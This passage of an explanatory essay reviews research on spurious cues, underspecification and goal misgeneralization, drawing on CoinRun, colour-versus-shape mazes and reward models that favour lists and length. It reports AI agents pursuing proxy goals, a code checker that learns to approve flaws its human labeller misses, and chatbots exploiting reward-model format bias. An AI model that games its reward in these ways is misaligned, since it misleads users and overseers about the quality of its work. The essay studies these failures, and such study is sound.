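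Nastl and Hardt stress that their results do not contradict the theory. Under the theory, causal features give the best worst-case accuracy if the data include every direct cause, those causes work the same way everywhere, and the features may change by any amount. They doubt that tables like theirs meet these conditions. Four features can hardly include every cause of diabetes, and causes can work differently in different places. Smaller classes, for instance, may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but they helped much less in California. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift, just as shape beats cap colour only when enough of the bottles come from reversed sites.

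### Why did the extra features help?

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to hidden confounding, in which something missing from the data affects both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If the data do not record the policy, the relation between income and food stamps will differ between states for no visible reason. A feature that carries information about the policy can then improve predictions, even if it causes nothing.

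A simulation illustrates this. Within each environment, the outcome rose with a feature, but the hidden variable differed so much between environments that the outcome seemed to fall with the feature in the pooled data. Ordinary regression learned the downward trend, and invariant risk minimization made a similar mistake. Giving the regression summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's average, restored the correct direction. Adding a non-causal feature that reflected the hidden variable improved accuracy further.

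Reddy and colleagues also reran the comparison on eight real datasets. These are the average accuracies in new environments:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which trains for the worst environment | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
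| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, which penalizes unequal errors between environments | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal features came last with every method. The other two feature sets were much closer in accuracy than Nastl and Hardt's headline suggests, and three of the five methods did slightly better with the smaller of the two than with all the features. But XGBoost, the most accurate method overall, did best with all the features.

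The explanation is stronger than the evidence that hidden confounding is present in these datasets. Reddy and colleagues infer it from changes in the features, the outcomes and the relation between them, but other processes could also produce those changes. One of their measurements also looks wrong. For seven of the eight datasets, they estimate that the environment adds between 1.88 and 2.13 units of information about the outcome once the features are known, but a yes-or-no outcome can't contain more than 1 bit.

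Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant predictors often perform worse than other predictors. The available environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and even a truly invariant set may predict poorly where the model will be used. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in patients with different skin tones. If the other looks the same in everyone, ignoring it too discards useful evidence without making the model more stable.

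Designers could settle this by collecting a few labelled cases from the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the number needed is at least of the order of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate set of features and its rivals. Halving the gap therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of cases. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better set. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful where conditions change most.

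Experiments in *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for generating private synthetic data, also fit this pattern. In one artificial test, features caused by the outcome stopped being informative. A model that used only the outcome's causes scored about 0.72 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing, while a model that used the features most correlated with the outcome in training scored about 0.49. In another test, the features caused by the outcome stayed informative, and keeping them helped.

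*CAFE* (2026) reports a better result for causal methods on real data. Its system builds new features using an approximate causal graph. On American census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance when the place or year changed. In two of the three tests, a competing method based on correlations did worse than a model with only the original features. But the system uses the graph as a rough guide, so its success doesn't show that designers should discard everything that isn't a cause.

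Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when each value of the feature appears equally often with each label. Removing it can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. If a designer stops the bottle machine from using cap colour, for example, it might start to rely on the typeface printed on the bottles' labels.

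### Letting the shape explain the cap

A system has to choose between using a cue and discarding it only if it must treat the cue the same way everywhere. A cap that is right 10% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the machine reverses what the cap indicates. A machine that could detect which kind of site it was at could therefore be right 90% of the time at all of them.

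The classifier could tell whether a site is reversed without anyone labelling bottles there. If errors from the shape and cap cues are independent, the two cues agree on 74% of bottles at an ordinary site but only 26% at a reversed one. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) turned this idea into a method called Stable Feature Boosting.

In the training environments, the method learns one set of features with a stable relation to the label and another set that is informative but unstable. It also calibrates the stable predictor, so that 80% of the bottles to which it gives an 80% chance of being glass really are glass. Suppose the machine then arrives at a reversed site where half the bottles are glass. The method goes through these steps:

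1. The stable predictor gives each bottle a provisional label in the form of a probability. Going by shape, the chance of glass is 0.8 for some bottles and 0.2 for the others.
2. The method estimates how reliable these labels are. If it drew a definite label for each bottle using these probabilities, a glass bottle would get the label "glass" with probability ε₁ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The corresponding figure for plastic, ε₀, is also 0.68. The method can calculate both from the probabilities in step 1.
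3. A second classifier learns to predict the provisional labels from the caps. Take the caps that mean "glass" at ordinary sites. Only 10% of these bottles are glass here, so their average provisional label is 0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.356.
4. The method corrects this figure for the mistakes in the provisional labels. The chance of glass, given such a cap, is (0.356 + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = 0.036/0.36 = 0.1, which is exactly right.
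5. The method combines the two predictions by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of glass, which are 1 here. If the shape gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of glass and the cap gives 1 to 9, the result is 4 to 9. The machine sorts the bottle as plastic.

The cap classifier learned from labels that are often wrong, but it ends up more accurate than the shape predictor that supplied them, because the mistakes average out over many bottles. In principle, the stable predictor only has to do better than chance, though a weaker one needs more unlabelled bottles.

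Step 4 assumes what Eastwood and colleagues call complementarity, meaning that once the true label and the environment are known, the stable features carry no further information about the unstable ones. For instance, among glass bottles at one site, those with misleading shapes must be no more likely than the rest to have misleading caps.

The paper's small example, translated here into bottles, shows that the assumption matters. Half the bottles are tall and half have red caps, independently of each other. At one site, a bottle is glass if it is tall and its cap is red. At the other, it is glass if it is tall and its cap is not red. Half the tall bottles and none of the short ones are glass at both sites, so the relationship between shape and glass is stable. The unlabelled bottles also look the same at both sites, so no method could learn from them what a red cap indicates. From cap colour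 alone, Stable Feature Boosting would estimate a 25% chance of glass for every bottle. It would therefore treat colour as useless, even though shape and colour together determine which bottles are glass at each site.

On Coloured MNIST, where the colour of a digit usually misleads in the test environment, the results were close to ideal:

| Method | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.9% |
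| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7% |
| Stable Feature Boosting before it adapts | 70.6% |
| Stable Feature Boosting after it adapts | 88.1% |
| Training on labelled images from the test environment | 89.9% |

When Eastwood and colleagues made colour uninformative, the method scored 69.2%, against 69.9% for invariant risk minimization, so trying to use a worthless cue did little harm. But Coloured MNIST suits the method well, because its makers chose each colour using only the label, which guarantees complementarity. Eastwood and colleagues also used test data to choose the settings for every method, as earlier researchers had done.

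The gains on real images were smaller. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each style serves in turn as the new environment. On sketches, ordinary training scored 65.4%, while Stable Feature Boosting scored 69.7% before adapting and 71.8% after, so only about a third of the gain came from adaptation. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different hospitals, ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and Stable Feature Boosting all scored about 90%. Lowering the learning rate and shortening the training run had raised ordinary training's score there by about 20 percentage points, far more than any special method added.

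Adaptation can help even when complementarity doesn't hold. On an artificial dataset that violates this assumption, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been slight in the test environment, or that a weaker condition is enough. They haven't identified that condition, so a designer can't check for it.

A more practical worry is that the provisional labels may come from a predictor that relies on a spurious cue. When Eastwood and colleagues retrained an ordinary model on its own provisional labels, in an environment where colour always indicated the wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 7.6% to zero. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the same weakness in other methods, where a spurious cue produces wrong labels and training on them spreads the error. Stable Feature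 Boosting avoids this problem only if the cues its stable predictor uses really are stable. If the parcel robot had learned from sites A and B that the shelf's shadow was stable, it would use the shadow to learn about the paint at a site where the lamps hung differently.

Another approach avoids sorting the cues. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models to learn what whole inputs with each label look like, then chose the label that made a new input most probable. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it can predict the label from the water behind a duck, but a model of the whole picture has to learn the duck as well. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 79.4%, against 32.2% for ordinary training, and the approach did best under distribution shift on all five of their benchmarks. Its lead on Camelyon17, 90.8% to 78.3%,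 calls for some caution because every network in that comparison was trained from scratch. Eastwood and colleagues got 90.2% from ordinary training with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

### Should asthma count in a patient's favour?

These experiments all measure how often a system gives the recorded answer. They can provide a reason to use a cue by showing that it improves accuracy where the system will operate, but they can't show that the designers intend the system to use it.

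Nastl and Hardt retell a case in which a cue improved predictions but did not serve the designers' goal. In the 1990s, researchers trained a model on records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to identify those who could safely stay at home. In the records, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Asthma therefore improves the predictions, and would continue to do so at any new hospital with the same policy. A comparison like Nastl and Hardt's would favour keeping it. But the designers wanted to know the risk of death at home, and the records showed the risk of death in hospital. A doctor who followed the model might send asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had saved others like them.

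Some of the extra features in the diabetes task are like the chest tube. Knowing whether someone has heart disease, for example, helps a health department count diabetes cases in a survey, but is little help to a clinic that wants to catch diabetes early. If a model predicts a lower chance of diabetes for uninsured people, it may also direct a screening programme away from people the programme was meant to reach, even if the model is accurate on average.

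A low score doesn't show that a cue is unintended either. If a tester records the place beside the conveyor as the right answer at every warehouse, the painted square will count as a reversed cue wherever staff have moved it. With enough such warehouses, ignoring the square will be the better choice according to the break-even calculation, even though the square defines the drop zone.

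## What if the training data fit more than one goal?

The bottle-sorting machine could lose accuracy by ignoring cap colour. Sometimes, though, the training data give no reason to prefer one cue over another. The parcel robot, for example, could earn every reward in training by looking for either the yellow square or the conveyor.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification. A pipeline, the whole procedure for training and checking a model, is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are examples that researchers set aside for checking. They come from the same source as the training data, so they usually contain the same coincidences. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents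 Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a standard model of epidemics. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and *D* the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch it, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. If case counts grow at a rate of 0.25 a day, a β of 0.5 with a *D* of 4 fits perfectly, and so does a β of 0.35 with a *D* of 10. But the first pair gives a peak with about 15% of the population infected, and the second gives about 36%. When they fitted the model to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on their starting guess for *D*, and some predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

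### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in practical systems. They trained 50 image classifiers of a common design, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. They then ran stress tests, which check behavior that the held-out data don't cover. Some used heavily distorted ImageNet photographs, and another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

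| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score under any of the distortions. Much larger models, pretrained on 300 million images, had a similar problem.

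The right answers in these tests are clear, since pixelating a picture of a duck doesn't change what it shows. Another case study, in which models predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients, is harder to judge. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network types. Their scores on held-out records ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale that measures how well a model picks out the patients at risk. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that aren't needed to diagnose the condition, the scores fell and spread out. Two models that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly about different patients or at different times.

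The models had learned, to varying degrees, to use the timing of blood tests. Most patients have blood taken in the morning, so a test at 3 a.m. suggests that the staff are worried. That worry is useful evidence if a hospital wants to know which patients most need a bed with closer monitoring tonight, but the cue has the same defect as the chest tube if the hospital wants a warning before its doctors notice anything.

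In the asthma case, the designers' intention conflicted with accuracy on the hospital records. When a task is underspecified, though, some model that follows the intended rule scores as well as the others, so choosing it need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on held-out records as one trained with it.

### A coin at the end of the level

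When a system acts instead of classifying, underspecification can affect which goal it pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports several experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one in a new situation. This differs from a failure of ability, in which the system gets stuck or does nothing useful.

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. Researchers trained it on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

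The coin did have some influence. The researchers calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could hit only by accident, and the trained agent missed the coin less often than that.

The far right and the wall had also always gone together, so it was unclear which one the agent was running towards. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so it seems to have learned to move right. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chose the moves and the part that assessed them had learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

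The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and rarer still when they did so in more levels. This worked because the agent was still rewarded for reaching the coin in those levels. A designer who thought of the coin as a finishing flag could have used the same levels but rewarded the agent for reaching the end, which would have encouraged it to ignore the coin. The levels with a randomly placed coin therefore gave the agent information about what its designers wanted, as well as more variety.

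### A yellow gem and a red line

Another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* removed position as a cue. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that was in a different place in each maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

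The researchers call the CoinRun result misgeneralization without qualification, but they apply the term to the maze result only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

The need for this condition follows from their formal definition, which has two parts. The agent's reward in the new situation must be low, and its path must be easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the result of a fixed rule that picks a move based on whatever the agent is facing. The researchers calculated the second part for simulated paths on a grid. The probability that a path was goal-directed was 99.99% when it led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 7% when it was mostly aimless wandering. This calculation can be done without knowing what the designers wanted, but someone has to say whether the gem or the red line counts before anyone can decide whether the reward is low.

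### The same training with another seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the maze result more closely and found that shrinking the agent's images to 64 by 64 pixels erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from not seeing the line.

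They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, and objects that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed. An agent heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, as before, but several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both kinds of agent had been trained with the same procedure, and both found their way through the mazes efficiently.

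This is probably because of how computers store colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so the agent can learn to find a yellow line from either. In the red grid, a yellow gem is bright and a green line is not. In the green grid, both are bright, but only the line has the familiar shape.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. If the explanation is right, agents that rely on the green grid should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. The two preferences were correlated, and one accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, which is good support but leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something about shape. Agents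 trained to find a red line on a black background could only have used the red grid, yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know why.

These results suggest that the original question of whether the agent follows colour or shape is too simple. An agent that takes a green line instead of a yellow gem seems to choose by shape, but the same agent may take the gem when the line is red. A tester who tried only one pair of objects could easily infer the wrong goal.

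They also show that one trained agent can reveal little about a training method. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. D'Amour and colleagues likewise advise treating a stress-test result as a fact about one trained model, and comparing models trained from several seeds before drawing conclusions about a design.

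### Was the gem a mistake?

Suppose the agent really does go by colour. The case for withholding the word "mistake" goes as follows:

1. In every training maze, the object that earned the reward was both yellow and a line.
2. An agent that looked for yellow things and an agent that looked for lines would therefore have earned the same rewards.
3. So the rewards can't explain why the agent chose the gem. The explanation must lie in its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to settle on some rules instead of others that fit the data equally well. In the maze this seems to include the way the picture stores colour, and the seed adds an element of luck.
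4. The choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to look for lines.

Designers can still use the test to learn which goal a system is likely to pursue when they haven't chosen one for it, and they need to know this before they deploy it in places with gems. The test doesn't determine which goal they should choose.

The epidemic model also required information that the data lacked, but doctors could get it by measuring how long patients stay infectious. In the maze, the missing information is which cue the designers wanted the agent to follow. There may be no answer, because someone who builds a maze to see whether an agent goes by colour or by shape may not care which it does.

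Often the intended goal is obvious, even when the training data is as ambiguous as the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek wonder whether a self-driving car might act differently in an area where the school buses are red instead of yellow. If it had learned to be careful only around yellow buses, that would be a serious error, even if every bus in its training data was yellow. The designers want to protect children getting off a school bus of any color.

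### Doesn't the reward function already decide?

An engineer might find this argument too philosophical, because a reward function is code and can calculate a reward for a situation that never came up in training. Anyone who wants to know whether the agent should have taken the gem could run the code.

In CoinRun this works well. The code rewards touching the coin wherever it is, so an agent that runs past it loses points. But in the maze the result depends on how the reward function identifies the object, which made no difference during training. Suppose three programmers each write a reward function. One checks whether the object is a line, another whether it is yellow, and the third whether it is the exact picture used in training.

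| What the code checks | Reward for the yellow line | Reward for the yellow gem | Reward for the red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a line? | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Is it yellow? | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Is it the training picture? | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All three programs give the same rewards in training, and the programmers may have chosen among them for convenience, without thinking about gems. With the program that checks for the training picture, the agent scores nothing whichever object it reaches, but it would be odd to conclude that both choices of object are mistakes.

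Ramanauskas and Şimşek had to write new rules for their test, so they made both objects end the episode and gave them different rewards. This made it easy to test many agents automatically. The rewards recorded which object an agent chose, and the larger one isn't proof of what the agent should have done.

The parts of the code that never ran also had no effect on the agent. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, a blog post about the causes of misbehavior in AI systems, points out that if a system isn't trained further during a test, its behavior there depends on the rewards it received earlier and how it generalizes, not on how the original reward function would score the test. With the same seed, the three programmers would get identical agents. If the code determined whether the agent was right to take the gem, the same behavior would be right for one programmer and wrong for the other two.

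Researchers' intuitions about such cases are not very reliable either. Alignment researchers often distinguish outer misalignment, in which the reward was wrong, from inner misalignment, in which the system generalized wrongly from a good reward. *Pop quiz*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an informal test on more than ten full-time researchers. Most classed one scenario as outer misalignment, and almost all classed a second as inner misalignment. But the second scenario was the first with more information added, so the first should have been classed as either inner misalignment or unclear. The sample is small, but the result suggests that even specialists can classify a failure before they have enough information to do so.

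Code can also give a definite answer that its programmers would reject. Suppose the engineers in the warehouse with the painted square reward the robot when a parcel comes to rest within a metre of a fixed point. They set that point at the centre of the square and didn't consider that someone might repaint the square elsewhere. When the staff paint a new square by the far door, the packers wait there, but the program still rewards parcels left beside the conveyor. The engineers would call this a bug, which shows that the program isn't their standard for what the robot should do.

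Still, the objection is partly right. A reward function is evidence of what its designers wanted, and strong evidence if they had the case in mind when they wrote it. The CoinRun researchers deliberately moved the coin and kept rewarding the agent for reaching it, so it is very unlikely that their real goal was for the agent to reach the end of the level.

### Two goals with the same best behavior

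Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a precise account of training that fits two goals. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. They represent a goal as a utility function, which scores each outcome, and a way of behaving as a policy. A policy is optimal for a goal if no other policy gets a higher average score.

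Let *U* be the goal the developers train for and *Ũ* some other goal. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between them if exactly the same policies are optimal for *U* and *Ũ* in every set of conditions used for training. The goals diverge substantially if, under some conditions, every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*.

Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about training methods that might return any agent that behaves optimally in the training conditions. If those conditions are ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, such a method might return an agent that competently pursues *Ũ* in other conditions. This is because the two goals have the same optimal policies in training, so an agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere is also optimal for *U* throughout training, and the method doesn't rule it out.

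Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and during training every label is right. The agent could learn to give the correct label, or to give the label the engineer would give. Both score perfectly until the agent meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that predicts the engineer's label will then call the code correct.

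The lemma shows that good behavior in training doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal, but it doesn't show how often agents learn a different one. It assumes that the training method favors none of the agents that perform equally well, whereas real learning systems favor some over others. For example, most of the maze agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, although the rewards in training favored neither. Such an inductive bias can make the intended goal more or less likely than the lemma alone would suggest.

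The definition of ambiguity is also symmetric, so training that is ambiguous between *U* and *Ũ* is ambiguous between *Ũ* and *U*. In the maze, the agent that took the gem misgeneralized if *U* is "reach lines" and succeeded if *U* is "reach yellow things". With the code checker, the choice of *U* is clear because the developers want to catch the flaws that their engineer misses.

### Searching for the revealing cases

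A few levels with the coin somewhere else are technically enough to end the ambiguity in CoinRun, because an agent that ignores the coin is then no longer optimal. In practice, that agent may be so close to optimal that training never corrects it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this problem and propose a remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

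They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal optimally there and still do worse than it could on the true goal. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, so the distinguishing levels are mostly those with the cheese elsewhere.

Ordinary training tries to maximize the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as good enough if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the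 shortfall allowed in training.

The proposed remedy uses regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An opponent, another part of the training program, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent practises on those. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to minimize the maximum regret that the opponent can find. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent can fill training with levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The average regret then rises from at most 0.01 to as much as 1, which is large enough to affect what the agent learns.

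In theory this gives a strong guarantee. An agent that can see the whole of each level could in principle play them all perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within 0.01 of zero, the agent's regret is at most 0.01 on any mixture of the game's levels, however different from the training mixture.

Real opponents are less thorough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. PLR⊥ stores levels on which the agent has done badly and returns to them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on a level. One version used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on that level, and another used a program that calculated the best possible score exactly.

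In the cheese-in-the-corner game, ordinary training failed unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, ordinary training succeeded with 1% and regret-based training with less. The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needs evidently varies by game, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

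The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact scores, was highly robust in every game even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But it requires knowing the best possible score, which nobody can calculate in most real tasks. When ACCEL had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in a more complicated game about keys and chests. The opponents also had trouble finding kinds of levels that they rarely or never encountered. If the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its random changes could create some.

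Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the proxy in advance, which is a strength because designers often can't predict what a system will learn to pursue. They do assume a reliable reward for the true goal in the levels that distinguish it from the proxy. They suggest that future work could treat the true goal as uncertain in those rare cases.

This assumption determines what the agent learns. In the game with the dish, the true goal was the cheese. If someone instead wanted a robot to clear tables, and the cheese was only what the last diner had left, the reward would be for reaching the dish. The opponent would then look for levels in which the robot went after the cheese, and the same algorithm would train the robot to go to the dish instead. Likewise, in the maze with the gem and the line, the algorithm could produce an agent that reliably looks for lines or one that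 reliably looks for yellow things, depending on which of the two was rewarded.

If the reward function is wrong in the revealing cases, a better opponent makes matters worse. In the warehouse example, the packers collect parcels from the painted square, but the code rewards delivery to a fixed point beside the conveyor. Ordinary training, with the square always in its usual place, might produce a robot that follows the paint, which is what the staff want. In minimax-regret training in a simulator, the opponent would soon find a warehouse with the square somewhere else. There the robot would carry its parcels to the square, earn no reward and incur the maximum regret. The opponent would choose more warehouses like that until the robot learned to ignore the paint.

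## When are length and formatting part of a good answer?

The warehouse engineers could write their reward as code, but nobody knows how to write code that recognises a good answer to any question a user might ask. Chatbot developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that are long or use lists and bold type. These features are sometimes part of what the user wanted, although researchers usually treat them as incidental cues.

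### Where the bonus for lists comes from

Training starts with comparisons. A person reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the usual way to connect scores with choices, which assumes that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability

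σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior.

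The comparisons record which answer people chose but not why. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could recognise only lists would fit these choices best by adding ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64 points for a list, since σ(0.64) is about 0.655.

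This bonus summarises the data accurately, but it has a larger effect when a system uses the scores to choose between answers. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the list scores higher, so the system picks it every time instead of 65.5% of the time.

This may partly explain another of Bharadwaj and colleagues' results. They had a language model rewrite answers as lists, then rewrite the results without the lists, so that both versions in each pair came from the rewriter. The preference models they tested favoured the list in 89.5% of pairs. This is much higher than the 65.5%, but the pairs are different, so the gap doesn't show that the models seriously exaggerate the preference for lists. When people judged a sample of the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time, so people must have preferred the list in most of these pairs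 too. For jargon and vague claims, disagreement was over 50%.

People also tend to choose longer answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. On another benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239.

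A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very little data. When Zhang and colleagues removed every example with a list from a training set, the resulting reward model showed almost no preference, choosing the list in 51% of test pairs. After they added comparisons favouring lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, it chose the list in 77.5%. A chatbot can easily exploit such a preference, because adding bullet points is simpler than improving the content.

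### Boiling water at 2,000 metres

Whether a bonus for lists is a fault depends on the request. If a user asks for the steps for descaling a kettle as a numbered list, the list is part of the task, just as the painted square is part of the robot's task, and a paragraph with the same steps would be a worse answer.

If the user only asks how to descale a kettle, a paragraph would be acceptable, but a list makes it easier to find their place each time they look back at the screen.

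Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils 2,000 metres above sea level. "About 93°C" is a complete answer. A heading, three bullet points and a bold summary might impress a judge but wouldn't help the user.

We can distinguish these cases by imagining the same answer without its formatting. In the first case, the chatbot no longer follows the instructions. In the second, the answer is harder to use. In the third, only the score drops. The same test works for length. Shortening a 500-word answer might violate the user's request for 500 words, remove explanation the user needs, or remove only padding.

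A fixed bonus or penalty for lists can't be right in every case, because the value of a list depends on the question. The comparisons don't show whether the list improved the answer, since they record only that someone chose the answer with the list.

### What blanket corrections cost

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when developers suppress the effect of length for every question. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, and tried two common corrections. One balances the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. The other, Odin, learns separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score.

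| Reward model | Agrees with people's choice | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both corrections reduced errors where people chose the shorter answer. But they more than doubled errors where people chose the longer one, and overall accuracy fell.

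Bu and colleagues label a comparison "length-sensitive" whenever the longer answer won, according to their appendix. Despite its name, the label doesn't show that the question called for a long answer, because some annotators may have wanted the detail and others may have been swayed by padding.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, interpret this kind of error differently. They point out that a rule that always picks the longer answer makes no mistakes on such comparisons, even though it considers only length. On their own test data, this rule would be 58% accurate overall. When a reward model stops following this rule, its errors on those comparisons should rise.

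This is a fair objection to treating the doubling as evidence of harm. The fall in overall accuracy is harder to dismiss, because overall accuracy includes the improvement on shorter answers. But accuracy here means agreement with annotators, so if they often rewarded padding, a better reward model would also have lower accuracy.

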